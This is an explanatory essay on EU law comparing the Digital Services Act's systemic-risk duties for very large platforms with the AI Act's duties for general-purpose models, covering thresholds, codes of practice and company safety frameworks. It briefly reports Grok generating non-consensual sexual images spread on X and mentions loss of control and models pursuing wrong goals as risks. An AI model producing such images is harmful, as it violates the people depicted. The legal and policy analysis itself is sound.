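# Systemic risk in EU law: from the Digital Services Act to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

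## What do the two laws require of large platforms and of AI model makers?

In European Union (EU) digital law, a systemic risk is a large-scale risk to society from a very widely used online service or a very capable AI model. Two EU laws require companies to look for such risks in their own products and reduce them. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 puts this duty on very large platforms, which are online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act of 2024 puts a similar duty on the providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. A provider is the company that offers the platform or places the model on the EU market.

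Large platforms have been under their systemic-risk duty since 2023 and have produced several yearly rounds of risk reports and audits. The duty for AI model makers took effect only in August 2025, and the EU could not enforce it until August 2026, so the platforms' record is the closest thing to evidence of how it may turn out.

Legal scholars have started to treat the two regimes as one kind of regulation. In *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, Palumbo (2026) argues that they leave more to companies' judgement than earlier EU rules on risk did. Data protection law already made firms assess risks to fundamental rights, which have a body of law behind them. The DSA and the AI Act also make firms assess risks to such things as public security and society as a whole, which are largely undefined and politically contested. The company makes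 the first judgement, and a public authority supervises it.

### The legal terms

Both laws are EU regulations, so they bind companies directly in every member state, whereas a directive works through national laws that each state has to pass. Both can also apply to companies based outside the EU. The AI Act, for example, covers a provider in San Francisco as soon as it places a model on the EU market.

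The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the systemic-risk rules in both regulations, though national authorities enforce much of EU law. The Commission also proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend and adopt. The AI Office is the Commission's department for the AI Act, and Article 3(47) of the Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission.

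In *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024) point out that the AI Office sits in the same directorate-general (a Commission department) that enforces the DSA. They see this as a danger to free speech because the Commission is a political body and both laws describe the risks broadly.

A regulation consists of binding articles, preceded by recitals that give the lawmakers' reasons. Recitals do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent legal information site, explains. Recital 118 of the AI Act covers a model built into a very large platform, such as an image generator within a social network. If the company manages the risks under the DSA, it is presumed to have met the matching AI Act duties too, unless significant risks emerge that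 the DSA does not cover. No article repeats this presumption, so its weight in court is uncertain.

Some details the lawmakers leave to the Commission, which settles them in one of two ways:

- **A delegated act** supplements a regulation or changes its non-essential parts, and the Parliament or the Council can block it. The Commission used one to set the rules for DSA audits. The AI Act lets it use another to move the computing-power threshold above which the law presumes that a model belongs in the top category.
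- **An implementing act** leaves the regulation as it is and sets uniform conditions for applying it, under the control of a committee of national representatives. If no adequate code of practice for AI models existed, for example, the Commission could write common rules in this form.

Until July 2026, the Commission could also use an implementing act to approve a code of practice and make it generally valid across the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that power. According to Recital 41, formal approval was not strictly necessary because the codes have limited legal effect.

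### The platform cycle

A platform whose EU audience passes the DSA's user threshold takes on extra duties only after the Commission designates it as a very large platform under Article 33. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider. The DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022, and the first designations followed on 25 April 2023, according to European Sources Online, a database of EU documents. The first group of platforms therefore came under the duties in late August 2023, about half a year before the DSA applied to all other online intermediaries on 17 February 2024.

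**Risk assessment (Article 34).** Article 34 of the DSA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) requires the provider to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks in the EU that come from the design of its service, the way it functions or what people do with it. CMPF, a media-freedom research centre at the European University Institute in Florence, stresses that the provider must look in particular at how its recommender and moderation systems promote each risk. The DSA names four groups of risk, ranging from illegal content to harm to minors.

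The first assessment is due on the day the duties begin, and the provider must do another at least once a year. It must also assess the risks before it launches any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. If the video service wants to add a feed for teenagers in March, and the feed is likely to have such an impact, the provider cannot wait until its next annual report in August to assess it.

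**Mitigation (Article 35).** The provider must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. It might change its feed, rewrite its terms of use, assign more moderators to one language or join a code of conduct. Palumbo finds nothing in the law to indicate that the measures must address every risk in the assessment. The provider chooses which risks to reduce and how, and the Commission supervises the choice. This makes the duty harder to check than a fixed standard. A regulator who thinks a feed is still too risky for teenagers has to show that the provider's measures were unreasonable or ineffective, instead of pointing to a required measure that is missing.

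**Audit (Article 37).** The provider must pay an independent organisation to audit it at least once a year. The audit covers all the DSA's due diligence duties and, according to a Council of the EU document, any commitments the provider has made under codes of conduct and crisis protocols. Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", which the EU's delegated rules describe as high but not absolute confidence that the audit has missed no misstatement. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the provider has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or explain why it will not.

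**Publication (Article 42).** Within three months of receiving the audit report, the provider must publish it together with the results of the risk assessment, the mitigation measures and its answer to the auditor. Because providers publish the assessment only after the audit, outsiders read it long after it was written.

**Supervision.** The same reports go to the Commission, which alone can enforce the extra duties. Its powers over very large platforms include investigations and fines. Articles 64 to 83 set out these powers, according to the outline in *Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Portuguese law firm VdA. Platforms must repeat the assessment every year.

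### The AI model cycle

**Notification (Article 52).** Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computing-power threshold, or of learning that it will. The two weeks can therefore start before the model is finished, for example when the provider plans a training run that will take the model past the threshold. Under Articles 51 to 56, as they stand in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, and it must publish a list of all models with systemic risk.

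Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and tell downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products, what the model can and cannot do. Providers of some free and open-source models are exempt from part of this. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers have four further duties under Article 55.

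Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires the provider to test what the model can do or tends to do, using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The tests must include adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model behave dangerously. The DSA does not require testing as a separate step. It mentions testing algorithms only as one measure a platform might take to reduce a risk.

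**Risk assessment and mitigation (Article 55(1)(b)).** This single-sentence duty is the AI Act's closest equivalent to Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. The provider must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. The reference to development has no parallel in the DSA, which deals with services that people already use. Article 55 sets no yearly deadline.

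**Incident reporting (Article 55(1)(c)).** The provider must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. For AI systems, the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

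**Cybersecurity (Article 55(1)(d)).** The provider must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Theft is a major concern, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers produced by training) can run it without the safeguards the provider has built around it. A platform has no single file whose theft would have the same effect.

Article 55 is short, and terms such as "state of the art" give engineers little guidance. Technical standards would normally supply the detail, but European standards bodies can take years to write them. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the AI code) as bridging this gap. Under its Safety and Security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework setting out how it will assess and limit systemic risk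 across its models. It also sends the AI Office a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards.

**Reliance on a code (Articles 55(2) and 56).** Signing a code is voluntary. Until a European standard exists, a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate that it complies. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate by other adequate means that it meets the same duties, and the Commission judges whether it has. Signing does not give a provider the presumption of conformity that comes with following a European standard, so it does not by itself establish compliance.

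Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these duties. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand information, evaluate models and order measures. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats these powers as the core of the AI Office's authority over model providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies, and that it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. It also reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the AI code.

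### The two cycles side by side

| Step | DSA: very large platforms | AI Act: models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Commission designates the service (Art. 33) | Provider notifies the Commission within two weeks; Commission can also designate (Arts. 51–52) |
| Testing | No separate step; one possible mitigation measure (Art. 35) | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing (Art. 55(1)(a)) |
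| Risk assessment | Every year, and before critical new features (Art. 34) | Required, without a yearly deadline (Art. 55(1)(b)) |
| Mitigation | Reasonable, proportionate and effective measures (Art. 35) | Required (Art. 55(1)(b)) |
| Serious incidents | No matching duty | Report without undue delay (Art. 55(1)(c)) |
| Cybersecurity | No matching duty | Protect the model and its infrastructure (Art. 55(1)(d)) |
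| Outside audit | Every year (Art. 37) | None in Art. 55 |
| Publication | Risk, mitigation and audit reports (Art. 42) | Summary of training content (Art. 53); no duty in Art. 55 to publish the risk assessment |
| Codes | Codes of conduct (Art. 45) | Codes of practice (Art. 56), usable to show compliance (Art. 55(2)) |
| Supervisor | Commission (Arts. 56 and 64–83) | Commission, through its AI Office (Arts. 88 and 91–93) |
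| Duties apply from | Late August 2023 for the first platforms; for later ones, four months after the Commission notifies them | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission can enforce from | The day the duties apply | 2 August 2026 |

The gaps in the right-hand column reflect gaps in the AI Act itself. The AI code fills some of them for companies that sign it, for example by requiring outside evaluation in some cases.

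In 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain tools for hiring or border control, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on schedule, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement the next day.

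Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a summary of Commission guidance by SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. Two models from the same company can therefore have different deadlines, even if both belong in the top category.

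## How did systemic risk pass from platform law into the AI Act?

The term "systemic risk" began in finance, entered platform law with the DSA and was carried into the AI Act during the 2023 negotiations. The Act's central duty closely resembles the DSA's, but the more technical rules in the AI code come from safety policies that AI companies began writing for themselves in 2023.

### From banks to platforms

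In finance, systemic risk is the danger that a whole system breaks down, rather than just one of its parts. When a local bank fails, for example, other banks lose the money it owed them, and some of them may fail too. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the idea from the bank runs of the 1930s to a 1998 EU directive on payment systems. After the 2008 crisis, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the whole financial system. Article 2(c) of the board's 2010 founding regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of "disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy.

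Palumbo treats the 2010 regulation as the first EU law to introduce the concept of systemic risk. Its definition proved hard to apply, but supervisors could at least study a fairly well-defined system and measure its debts and capital. The DSA applied the term to online platforms, where there were no such measures. It doesn't define systemic risk but lists risks in Article 34, including harm to elections and fundamental rights. Palumbo finds no earlier EU law that used the concept for social values of this kind. There is also no accepted theory of how posts and recommendations damage public debate, comparable to the account of how unpaid debts bring down banks. The AI Act took over the term from the DSA, still without an accepted theory of how such harms arise.

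### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and required a notice to the public for some others. The Commission expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5% to 15% of all applications. A company that supplied a model for another company's high-risk product would only have had to cooperate with the product's maker. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) explains that the Commission mostly had in mind models trained for one task, such as classifying images.

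The member states' position then shifted with the presidency of the Council, which rotates every six months. Slovenia's draft of late 2021 explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France's 2022 draft extended some of the high-risk duties to it. Under the Czech presidency, the member states agreed to keep that extension but left the details to a later implementing act. A provider could still avoid the rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The Council adopted this position on 6 December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

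The Parliament was slower and so had time to react. Its June 2023 position required providers of foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They had to involve independent experts. This was already close to a systemic-risk duty in substance, but the Parliament put it among the rules on high-risk uses, where it fitted badly, and applied it to every foundation model, whatever its capabilities.

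Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. They agreed on transparency duties for all general-purpose models and created a new category, systemic risk, with heavier duties for the most capable ones.

Kutterer, writing a month later from a leaked compromise text, described the change as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk. A tool that sorts job applications is high-risk because of what an employer does with it. A systemic risk is not tied to one use, so the duty falls on the maker of the model before anyone knows all the products it will end up in. Some critics saw this as a break with the Act's original method of matching rules to risks. Kutterer disagreed, since the heaviest duties still fall where lawmakers expect the greatest risk, and only a few companies carry them. Kutterer thought the definition was the weak point,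 because the Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models, but never explains how capability and risk are connected.

### What the two texts share

The wording of the two laws is closest where they describe harm. Article 34 of the DSA refers several times to "actual or foreseeable negative effects", for example on fundamental rights, elections and public health. Article 3(65) of the AI Act has almost the same phrase, "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and applies it to society as a whole, to fundamental rights, and to public health, safety and security. The AI Act also requires a significant impact on the EU market, which the DSA's list does not. That requirement looks more like the 2010 financial definition, which also refers to the internal market. The likeness could be a coincidence, though. Palumbo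 points out that the DSA and the AI Act both rest on the EU's power to remove obstacles within the internal market, and a reference to the market would be natural in any law with that basis.

The two laws are also structured similarly, with basic duties for every provider and further duties for a few, who must assess and mitigate systemic risks under the Commission's supervision.

Both laws also use codes, though the parallel is looser. By 2023 the Commission had spent a decade promoting voluntary codes for internet companies on subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. Joining a code is one way for a platform to reduce a risk under the DSA, whereas following one helps a provider show that it complies with the AI Act. Kutterer notes that codes already helped show compliance in EU data protection law, so the AI Act combined an instrument familiar from platform regulation with a legal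 function from data protection.

A platform that disputes its designation under the DSA has to go to court, as Zalando and Amazon did, but under the AI Act a provider can first try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. Kutterer traces this step to the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 competition law that gives the largest technology companies a similar chance to object.

Some of this borrowing is on record. The AI Act's recitals name the DSA and explain how the two laws fit together. Palumbo also cites preparatory documents and Commission guidance that call for applying the two regimes consistently. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the AI code also acknowledged drawing on platform regulation. Their opening statement in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation among the sources that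 informed their work.

The claim that negotiators modelled Article 55 on the platform duty is inferred from the resemblance between the two. Kutterer writes that the December compromise drew on elements of the DSA, but the Commission's contribution to it was not public at the time. Kutterer offers only a "likely" explanation for the compromise's shape, citing the pressure of the deadline and the debate about existential risk as well as the similarity to content moderation. The inference is still strong, because the same institutions used nearly the same phrase and the same pair of duties within two years.

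The negotiators are much less likely to have copied the platform duty because they had seen it work. The first platforms did not have to complete their assessments until late August 2023, and the public did not see the reports until late 2024. As Kutterer observed, the technology sector had little experience of assessing systemic risk when the negotiators settled the AI rules.

### Models built into platforms

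Recital 118 of the AI Act connects the two laws. For models built into very large platforms, risk management under the DSA is presumed to satisfy the AI Act as well, except for significant risks that the DSA does not cover. Palumbo gives the example of Imagine, an image generator built into Instagram and Facebook.

Suppose a social network company adds a chat assistant built on its own model. The company examines whether the assistant spreads false claims about an election and takes measures against them under the DSA. Under the recital, it does not have to repeat this work for the AI Office. If the assistant turns out to be good at finding flaws in power station software, the presumption probably does not help the company, because that danger has little to do with the risks listed in the DSA.

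Kutterer found three difficulties with the presumption. First, it seems to assume that the platform developed the model itself. If the platform licensed the model from another company, that company has the AI Act duties while the platform has the DSA duties, and it is unclear why one company's assessment should count for the other. Second, the recital assumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, because otherwise the AI Act would impose no risk duty that could be presumed fulfilled. Third, a smaller model can cause the same harm on a platform while staying outside the AI Act's top category.

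Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, shows why the overlap matters. It produced sexual images of people without their consent, and the images reached a mass audience on X. Hacker and colleagues call this a nearly perfect example of a risk that arises when a model and a platform combine. A review of only one of them could miss how easily the model makes the images or how fast they spread. Hacker and colleagues want closer coordination between the two regimes, whereas Recital 118 mainly saves companies duplicate work.

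### Palumbo's case for a single model

Palumbo reads the recital as a sign that the DSA and the AI Act contain one regulatory model with no precedent in EU law. On this view, their differences in wording matter little in practice. The argument begins with the word "system". A risk can be systemic because it comes from a large technical system or because it threatens a system on which society depends, and Palumbo thinks both laws cover both senses. For example, a feed that shows millions of people false posts about polling stations can damage an election, while a single such post misleads only a few voters.

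Reducing systemic risk can also give platforms power over other people. For example, a platform might limit the reach of lawful but misleading posts to reduce a risk to elections. Its users then lose some freedom of expression because of a decision about risk by a private company acting under a public duty. Legislators and public authorities normally make choices of this kind, so Palumbo calls the companies' role "quasi-regulatory". The EU's courts have not settled the dispute over whether the DSA can require limits on lawful speech, but large platforms already report such limits as risk measures.

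Finally, the Commission can influence these decisions both before and after a company makes them. An outsider who sees a platform change its rules may be unable to tell whether the company or the Commission initiated the change.

Most of the evidence for this account comes from platforms. Palumbo accepts that the power over other people's rights is most visible under the DSA, and that other scholars have discussed the mixing of public and private decisions only in that context. But the argument can be extended to AI. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) warns in its preamble that measures against biological weapons should not unduly reduce a model's usefulness for medicine. A provider that makes its model refuse certain questions about viruses is deciding what legitimate researchers can get help with, much as a platform decides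 which lawful posts people see.

Hacker and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the two laws share one idea of risk. In finance, systemic risk comes from connections between institutions. The DSA captures some of this because it covers how a service works and how people use it, while the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of single, very advanced models. Hacker and colleagues find the AI Act's approach too narrow and prefer the DSA's. Palumbo replies, in effect, that the harms are alike even if they spread by different routes.

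The single-model thesis is most convincing on the division of labour, in which the company judges the risks and the Commission supervises. It is less convincing on how a company should find a risk and when it has to stop. The DSA gives AI providers little guidance on either question, and the drafters of the AI code drew on the AI industry's own practice.

### The companies' own safety frameworks

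In 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, the AI company Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels. Each level describes potentially dangerous capabilities and the measures the company should have in place to contain or release a model with them. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Such policies are known as frontier safety frameworks.

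These frameworks are built around if-then commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as protocols that trigger a set response when a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. The framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is a simple example. According to extracts in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it has thresholds for biological threats and offensive hacking, and each requires level 2 protection against misuse of the released product and against security breaches. G42 must have this protection in place before a model reaches the threshold. Once a model does, the company must define a more advanced threshold with stronger protection.

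In a DSA assessment, the platform looks at a service that people already use and judges which harms to society are serious enough to act on. A frontier safety framework fixes part of that judgement in advance, so the company already knows what it must do if a test result exceeds a threshold. The weakness is that the company also sets the threshold and runs the test. Some thresholds have still had practical effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold.

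Governments took up the approach at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models, define thresholds at which a risk would be unacceptable without safeguards, and apply those safeguards. They also pledged to stop developing a model if they could not make it safe. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), they were to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and 17 Chinese developers made similar commitments. Soder and Prović point out that nobody was responsible for checking whether the Seoul signatories kept their promises.

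This material could enter EU law through Article 56 of the AI Act, which requires codes of practice to take international approaches into account. The chairs of the drafting groups used this provision from the start. In November 2024, the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* proposed "if-then" rules under which a model with a certain capability would need certain safeguards. Each provider would write a Safety and Security Framework that sorted dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity, at least one of them intolerable without safeguards, and matched the tiers to safety and security measures. The chairs did not yet know what the tiers should be and asked respondents whether a standard or consensus was already forming.

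The second draft kept the framework as one of its commitments. By March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had made the decision rule more explicit. A provider would set its criteria for acceptable risk beforehand, compare its analysis with them, and use the comparison in deciding whether to proceed with a model. The chairs also dropped the performance indicators they had planned for the code. The first draft drew 354 written responses and the second drew 336, so companies were far from the only contributors.

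Soder and Prović conclude that the AI code's framework "mirrors" the policies of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and makes them more specific. The code has since begun to influence company policies in turn. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a template for companies that need a framework. The August 2025 version draws mainly on the code and secondarily on what existing company policies have in common.

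### Three provisions and their origins

The duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level" follows the DSA's approach. AI companies' own frameworks had concentrated on a few extreme dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Article 55 is meant to protect a wide range of public interests, including fundamental rights and society as a whole, which makes it much closer to Article 34 of the DSA.

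Measure 4.1 of the AI code comes from the company frameworks. The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires them to act before going further, if necessary by withholding or withdrawing the model. The DSA does not set a comparable threshold in advance at which a platform must stop.

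Measure 4.1 requires signatories to use capability tiers for the four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, such as a threat to privacy, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Signatories must therefore apply the method from the company frameworks to dangers that AI companies were mostly already testing for, but have more flexibility with the broader concerns familiar from platform law. This is one reason the choice of the four risks was so contentious.

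The security rules also follow the company frameworks, though the drafters loosened them. Article 55(1)(d) requires only an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The first draft of the code left open which standards should apply. An early template by METR, apparently written for the third draft, called for security of at least "RAND SL3". SL3 is the third of five levels in a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. The report ranks defences by the attackers they can withstand.

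The final code mentions the RAND report only as an example of useful guidance. Under Measure 6.1, each signatory sets its own "Security Goal" by naming the attackers it intends to keep out. These attackers must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. The code's glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A signatory that expects stronger attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service, must include them too, but the code leaves that forecast to the signatory.

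## Why does one law count users and the other computing power?

The DSA deals with services that people already use, so lawmakers could count the users. The AI Act's duties can begin before a model has any users, so lawmakers needed something they could measure earlier. They chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model.

The choice of measure also matches the source of the risk. *The Regulatory Interplay Between the AI Act and the DSA* (Karathanasis, 2025) locates that source in the model for the AI Act and in the service for the DSA.

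### Counting users

Under Article 33 of the DSA, a platform or search engine qualifies as very large when it averages at least 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU, about a tenth of the population. If the population changes by 5% or more, the Commission must adjust the threshold to keep it at a tenth.

Companies count their own users. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a search engine must publish its average number of active recipients at least once every six months, and Recital 77 and Commission guidance from 2023 describe who counts as one. An active recipient is anyone who engages with the service at least once in the period, for example by seeing content on it, with or without an account. Companies should avoid counting the same person twice where they can, and they may leave out bots.

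Small differences in how platforms count users can affect whether they are designated. The games platform Roblox reported 46.6 million users before the Commission designated it in August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission: ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox Are Very Large Online Services*. A count 4% lower would have put it below the threshold.

The German fashion retailer Zalando took a dispute of this kind to court. Zalando sells its own goods and those of partner merchants on the same site, and only the partner business makes it a platform under the DSA. The site had more than 83 million active recipients, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million counted, based on the partners' share of sales. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in *Zalando v Commission* in September 2025. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the partners' offers, so the Commission was entitled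 to assume that all of them had. A company that mixes two services therefore has a strong reason to keep separate records for each.

### Measuring capability

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to establish for a new model, so the Act also uses training compute as a proxy. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

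The exact number was a late compromise. Kutterer reports that negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range. A prominent July 2023 paper had suggested 10^26 as an example of the point at which a model might have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities".

A provider can try to rebut the presumption in its two-week notification to the Commission, though under the Act this should succeed only "exceptionally". It is unclear what the provider has to prove. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) treats the rebuttal as a claim that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues think a very capable model could also fall outside the category because it has near-perfect safeguards. The difference matters for a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but has safeguards that reliably prevent it. On Hacker and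 colleagues' reading, its provider might escape Article 55 and would then have no duty under that article to maintain those safeguards.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the training data, the kinds of input and output, and benchmark results.

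Two of the criteria in Annex XIII concern users: the number of registered end-users and the model's reach among businesses. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. Neither number is enough to classify a model automatically as posing systemic risk. A provider with 12,000 business customers and a model below 10^25 FLOP has no extra duties until the Commission designates the model. After designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment every six months if it has new reasons.

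### A worked example

Engineers estimate the compute of a training run with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. The six comes from adding the operations each parameter takes part in for each token during training, roughly two when the model makes a prediction and roughly four more when the training program works out how to correct the model.

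Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the same figures for DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

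If a start-up trained a model as large as Meta's and sold it to 200 engineering firms in the EU, it would have all the duties of Article 55 from the beginning, unless it could rebut the presumption. DeepSeek, with a mass audience, has those duties only if the Commission designates its model or if the legal count of computing power is higher than the formula suggests. The count could be higher because Recital 111 includes computing power used to improve a model before release, such as for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Under a test based on audience, DeepSeek would be more likely than the start-up to have these duties.

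### The case for each measure

Meyers and colleagues summarise the argument for using compute. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or they pursue the wrong goals. People are also likely to use them more widely and rely on them more heavily. Compute is also a fairly objective measure that outsiders can verify, and a company planning a training run knows roughly how much compute it will use long before it knows what the model can do.

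Meyers and colleagues nevertheless suggest the number of users as an alternative. They accept that it is imperfect, but it reflects the idea that risk grows with the number of people exposed. It is also easier to measure, harder to manipulate and independent of any particular technology. Amazon and Microsoft, which both host AI models for business customers, were among the project's supporters, though the views are the authors' own.

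Counting users works well for harms that need a large audience, such as a chatbot giving millions of voters the wrong polling date, but badly for harms that one person can cause. If a model can help somebody build a biological weapon, its thousandth user may be as dangerous as its 45 millionth, and a count that begins after release comes too late. Also, nobody can reliably count the people running downloaded models on their own computers.

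### Compute as a weakening proxy

Kutterer warned soon after the political deal that a compute threshold would "decay over time". Smaller models trained on more and better data were already outperforming some larger ones, and a threshold set for 2023's models would leave out a growing number of capable successors.

Meyers and colleagues describe several techniques that have since weakened the link. In distillation, a smaller model learns from examples or answers generated by a large one, and can come close to its performance at a fraction of the cost. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, improves its reasoning without another huge training run on new text. The legal count covers such training but not the computing a model does later, while it works on a user's question, which accounts for part of reasoning models' ability.

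The Commission has closed part of the gap for distillation. Its guidelines treat a smaller, distilled version as part of the original model's life cycle if the original provider made it or had it made. This rule does not apply if another company distills the model independently, even though the smaller model may have the same dangerous abilities.

The main defence of the threshold is that it was only ever a first filter. Meyers and colleagues criticise it in other respects, but credit it with getting the rules started without a long argument over Annex XIII. They expect it to matter less as the AI Office gains experience, since few companies make such models and the Office can examine them individually. That is plausible, but a provider just below the threshold has no duty to come forward, so the outcome depends on how actively the Office uses its power to designate.

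### The moving frontier

Hacker and colleagues object to the definition behind the number as well. Because high-impact capabilities are those of the "most advanced" models, the standard rises with every new release, which they call the "moving target problem". A model that was among the best in 2024 could be far behind by 2026 and no longer count as a systemic risk, even if the same hospitals and banks still use it and it still makes the same mistakes. If progress slowed and many models performed about equally well, it would also be hard to say which were the most advanced.

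The DSA largely avoids this problem because a service loses its designation only after its own audience has stayed below the threshold for a full year. TikTok's growth, for example, does not by itself end Facebook's designation as a very large platform.

The fixed number in Article 51 weakens the objection. A model above 10^25 FLOP stays in the category even as its rivals improve, unless its provider convinces the Commission that it doesn't belong there or the Commission raises the threshold. A relative standard also makes some sense for certain dangers. If dozens of models can already give the same help with a cyberattack, strict duties on one of them achieve little. This reasoning fails for discrimination, because an old model that rejects qualified job applicants harms them however many better models exist.

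Hacker and colleagues do not want the duties of Article 55 to apply to every model. They accept that lawmakers may limit these duties to spare small companies or to concentrate enforcement. They propose writing those limits openly into the law, instead of defining systemic risk as something only the most advanced models can cause.

### The biology model outside the rules

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can escape the rules despite posing one of the dangers lawmakers had in mind. ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A scientist enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the larger versions only through an online service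 with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. Small improvements at several steps can add up. For example, if an attacker's chance of completing each of four independent steps rose from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all four would double, from about 6% to 13%.

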